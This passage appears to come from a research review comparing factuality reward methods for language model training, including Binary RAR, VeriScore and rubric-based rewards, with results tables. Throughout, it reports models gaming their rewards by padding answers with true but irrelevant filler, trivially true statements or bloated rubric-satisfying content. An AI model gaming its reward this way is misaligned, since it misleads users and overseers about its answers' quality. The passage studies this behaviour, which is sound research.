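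|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.2 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 54.7 | 18.7 |
| VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 53.9 | 17.9 |

Binary RAR and VeriScore reduced hallucination by similar amounts, and nearly all of Binary RAR's advantage came from biographies. They differed more in answer quality, which Binary RAR mostly preserved. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR had a clearer lead on hallucination, cutting the average rate from 66.2% to 37.7%, while VeriScore cut it to 46.9%.

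Binary RAR made the 8B model more selective. The average number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model trained on VeriScore exploited its reward by adding correct but irrelevant information and replacing informative details with broad, trivially true statements. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found similar behavior when they left out their relevance term. The VeriScore reward in this comparison also seems to have lacked a relevance term, so its low AlpacaEval score shows a weakness only in rewards that count claims without checking relevance.

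An all-or-nothing reward gives the model no incentive to pad its answers and some incentive to shorten them, because extra claims can lower the reward but can't raise it. The KL penalty, a training term that penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour, limits this shortening. In an ablation with a penalty weight of 0.001, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers, which lowered its AlpacaEval score. A weight of 0.003 prevented this. The main 8B run used 0.001 without its answers becoming this short, so the ablation was probably on the 4B model, and a weight that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

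The same incentive can be useful for short questions, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns full reward. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the trained 8B model declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The writer of a long report instead needs to leave out individual doubtful claims, and the biography results suggest the reward can teach this too.

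### Is it the splitting or the score?

Unlike VeriScore, Binary RAR doesn't split the response into claims, and its reward has only two values. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried changing one of these features at a time.

| | Graded score | Binary score |
|---|---|---|
| Response split into claims | VeriScore: answer quality fell sharply | VeriScore with a pass mark of 0.5: answer quality fell |
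| Response read whole | Rating from 0 to 10: the model exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles | Binary RAR: answer quality nearly unchanged |

They conclude that the reward has to be binary and has to judge the response as a whole. The evidence for the second part is weak because the split version uses a very different rule, passing any response with at least half of its claims supported. That rule tolerates many errors, and a writer can meet it by padding. For example, a response with 12 of 30 claims supported fails, but adding six easy true claims brings it to 18 of 36, which passes. A fairer test would split the response, check each claim for contradictions and give a reward of 1 only if there were none. The comparison doesn't include that combination.

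A third difference is that VeriScore requires claims to be supported, while Binary RAR penalizes only contradictions. The team tested the effect of this difference by rewarding the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict. With this reward, all responses score the same when none of the retrieved pages are relevant, which was meant to reduce noise from failed searches. But the model again learned to write correct statements that were less relevant, and its AlpacaEval score fell. So accepting claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts doesn't by itself explain Binary RAR's results.

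The verifier in Binary RAR may also split responses into claims, since it is prompted to check each factual claim against the search results. But the method does remove the list of claims and the count, so adding another true statement no longer raises the reward. This is most likely why the model didn't learn to pad.

The VeriScore run also stopped after 1,000 training steps because the model's general abilities were deteriorating, whereas the other runs typically lasted 2,000. The hallucination rates are therefore hard to compare, since more training with VeriScore might have reduced errors further while making quality even worse.

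*Only Say What You Know* includes a comparison by a different team, which trained four models with each reward and measured F1@K with VeriScore.

| Model | Original | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, and neither improved the two smaller Qwen models by more than a fraction of a point. F1@K doesn't measure relevance, so it can't show whether Binary RAR produced less padding. But these results give no reason to think that a reward that avoids splitting responses into claims makes a model much more factual.

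Binary RAR would also be hard to apply to a research report. The verifier receives at most about 4,100 tokens of evidence for the whole response, while the VeriScore reward retrieved up to about 1,000 tokens for each claim. Eight passages can't cover 200 claims, so most errors would pass because the evidence wouldn't address them.

### Reproducing the methods

Amatya and colleagues retrained five factuality methods on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them the same way. Three of the methods depend on claim counts. FLAME trains on pairs of responses ranked by factual precision, FactAlign uses F1@100, and the third uses the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. KnowRL and FAITH were designed around short answers, so their poor results on long texts are weak evidence about the effects of counting claims.

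The table shows results for 490 biographies. The last column is the average number of supported claims that a language model judged irrelevant to the request, calculated from the study's counts before and after filtering.

| Method | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Irrelevant supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 1.4 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.9 |
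| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 1.3 |
| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 1.1 |

None of these three methods clearly beat the untrained model. The only significant gain came from the reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which raised F1@K on biographies by 0.017 once irrelevant claims were filtered out.

Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims, which they call filler, in 36% of the biographies written by the model trained with that reward. They describe this as reward hacking and show that the reward rises with the number of filler claims in a response. In one example, the model was asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The factual part of its reward was 0.93, which is what 13 supported claims out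 of 13 would earn. If it had stopped after writing that it had no information, it would have earned zero.

The example shows that filler earns reward, but the study doesn't show that training taught the model to write it. Among the methods that gave long answers, 36% to 46% of biographies contained filler, so the 36% figure is the lowest in that group. The untrained model also had slightly more irrelevant supported claims per biography than the trained one. On the study's other long-form test, which used fact-seeking instructions, the trained model had slightly more, 4.4 against 4.0.

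Training was probably too brief to change the model's behavior much. It ran for 400 steps, or 11% of the published number, and updated only a small set of added weights. The average reward rose by just 0.014 in the first of two runs, which left out the relevance term. The second run included the term, which made no measurable difference. Results from so little training don't contradict the 11-point gain in win rate that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported. In *Only Say What You Know*, Llama gained more than six points with a VeriScore reward, which is also some evidence that longer or different training can work.

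The amount of filler is uncertain too. Two of the researchers checked a sample of claims. Where they agreed, the relevance filter was right about 99% of the claims it had kept but only 55% of those it had removed, so many of the claims labelled as filler may have been relevant. Filtering lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on the instructions, and Amatya and colleagues treat these drops as upper bounds.

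Tests of FactAlign give mixed evidence about whether a high target K leads to padding. The model its developers trained didn't pad. On 190 questions, it made 45.2 claims per response, compared with 46.0 for the model it started from, while supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 and unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. Amatya and colleagues trained a smaller model, Gemma 2B, with the same method but without the general-purpose examples the developers had mixed in. Its responses shrank from 705 words to 593, but the number of claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. Unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones, and F1@100 fell from 0.428 to 0.401. The general-purpose examples may have kept the developers' model from writing this way, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

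### Longer answers under rubric rewards

Rubrics can encourage extra claims without counting them, because many of their weighted criteria test whether the answer contains a particular fact. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions with rewards of this kind. Their results are relevant to research agents such as DR Tulu, which also learned mainly from rubrics.

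In a classification of about 13,000 criteria from 500 medical rubrics, criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way an answer could be wrong or bloated.

During training on the medical questions, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence criteria the model satisfied, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Three leading models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, their ratings for completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness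 fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. These changes occurred even though a strong verifier applied the rubrics fairly accurately.

Mahmoud and colleagues also counted the claims in answers to 200 questions at eight points in training. Among answers to the same question, those that satisfied more of the presence criteria tended to contain more claims (correlation 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria satisfied (−0.01).

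Factual precision may therefore not reflect the problem. If an answer grows from 20 claims with 4 errors to 50 claims with 10 errors, its precision stays at 0.80, but it contains six more errors. Liu and Wang's sum, with 0.6 subtracted per claim, would rise from 4 to 10. Adding either score to a rubric reward wouldn't discourage this growth.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and they trained each model only once. On HealthBench, where 76.1% of the weight rewards presence, the same model's answers grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and its overall quality fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. This fits their explanation, although the questions also differed. They suggest changing the criteria's weights or adding criteria that target specific faults, but tested neither.

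### What each remedy fixes

The Kelvane Bridge passage starts with a score of 3/4. The next table shows how five changes to its text would affect that score under different remedies, assuming each remedy works perfectly. The obvious facts are about the bridge, for example that people have crossed it. The whole-response check gives 1 throughout because no source contradicts the passage.

| Change to the passage | Precision | Duplicates removed | Obvious claims removed | Irrelevant claims removed | Whole-response check |
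|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Repeat the opening date in three other ways | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Add three obvious facts | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Add three true facts about other bridges | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Replace Moe's false job with vague praise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Delete everything except the opening date | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

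Deduplication, which both Core and TriQua use, stops a writer from earning credit twice for the same fact. It doesn't prevent padding with different facts, and the model's answer to the question about Leon Wildes contained many of these.

Informativeness weights remove statements that would be true of almost any subject. But facts about immigration law still count as informative under Core's definition, because knowing that Leon Wildes is a person doesn't make them likely. Core can also multiply a claim's weight by a yes-or-no judgement of whether its source sentence is relevant, which would remove these facts if the judgement were correct.

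Relevance terms address padding, the habit that models most clearly learned in training. The version in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* applies to the whole answer, so a good answer can contain some filler without losing its relevance bonus, and a large enough reward for detail can outweigh that bonus. Filtering individual claims is stricter, but a filter as unreliable as the one in the reproduction study would also remove useful background and teach writers to leave it out.

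**Whole-response checks** make all three kinds of padding pointless, but they still let the writer invent details that no source discusses, and they make short answers safer than long ones.

None of these remedies penalizes the last two changes in the table. A target for the number of supported claims would lower the score of the one-date answer, but it would also reward padding again until the report reached the target. A question-specific checklist of required facts avoids this, but the rubric results show that it also needs a penalty for what the writer adds beyond the list.
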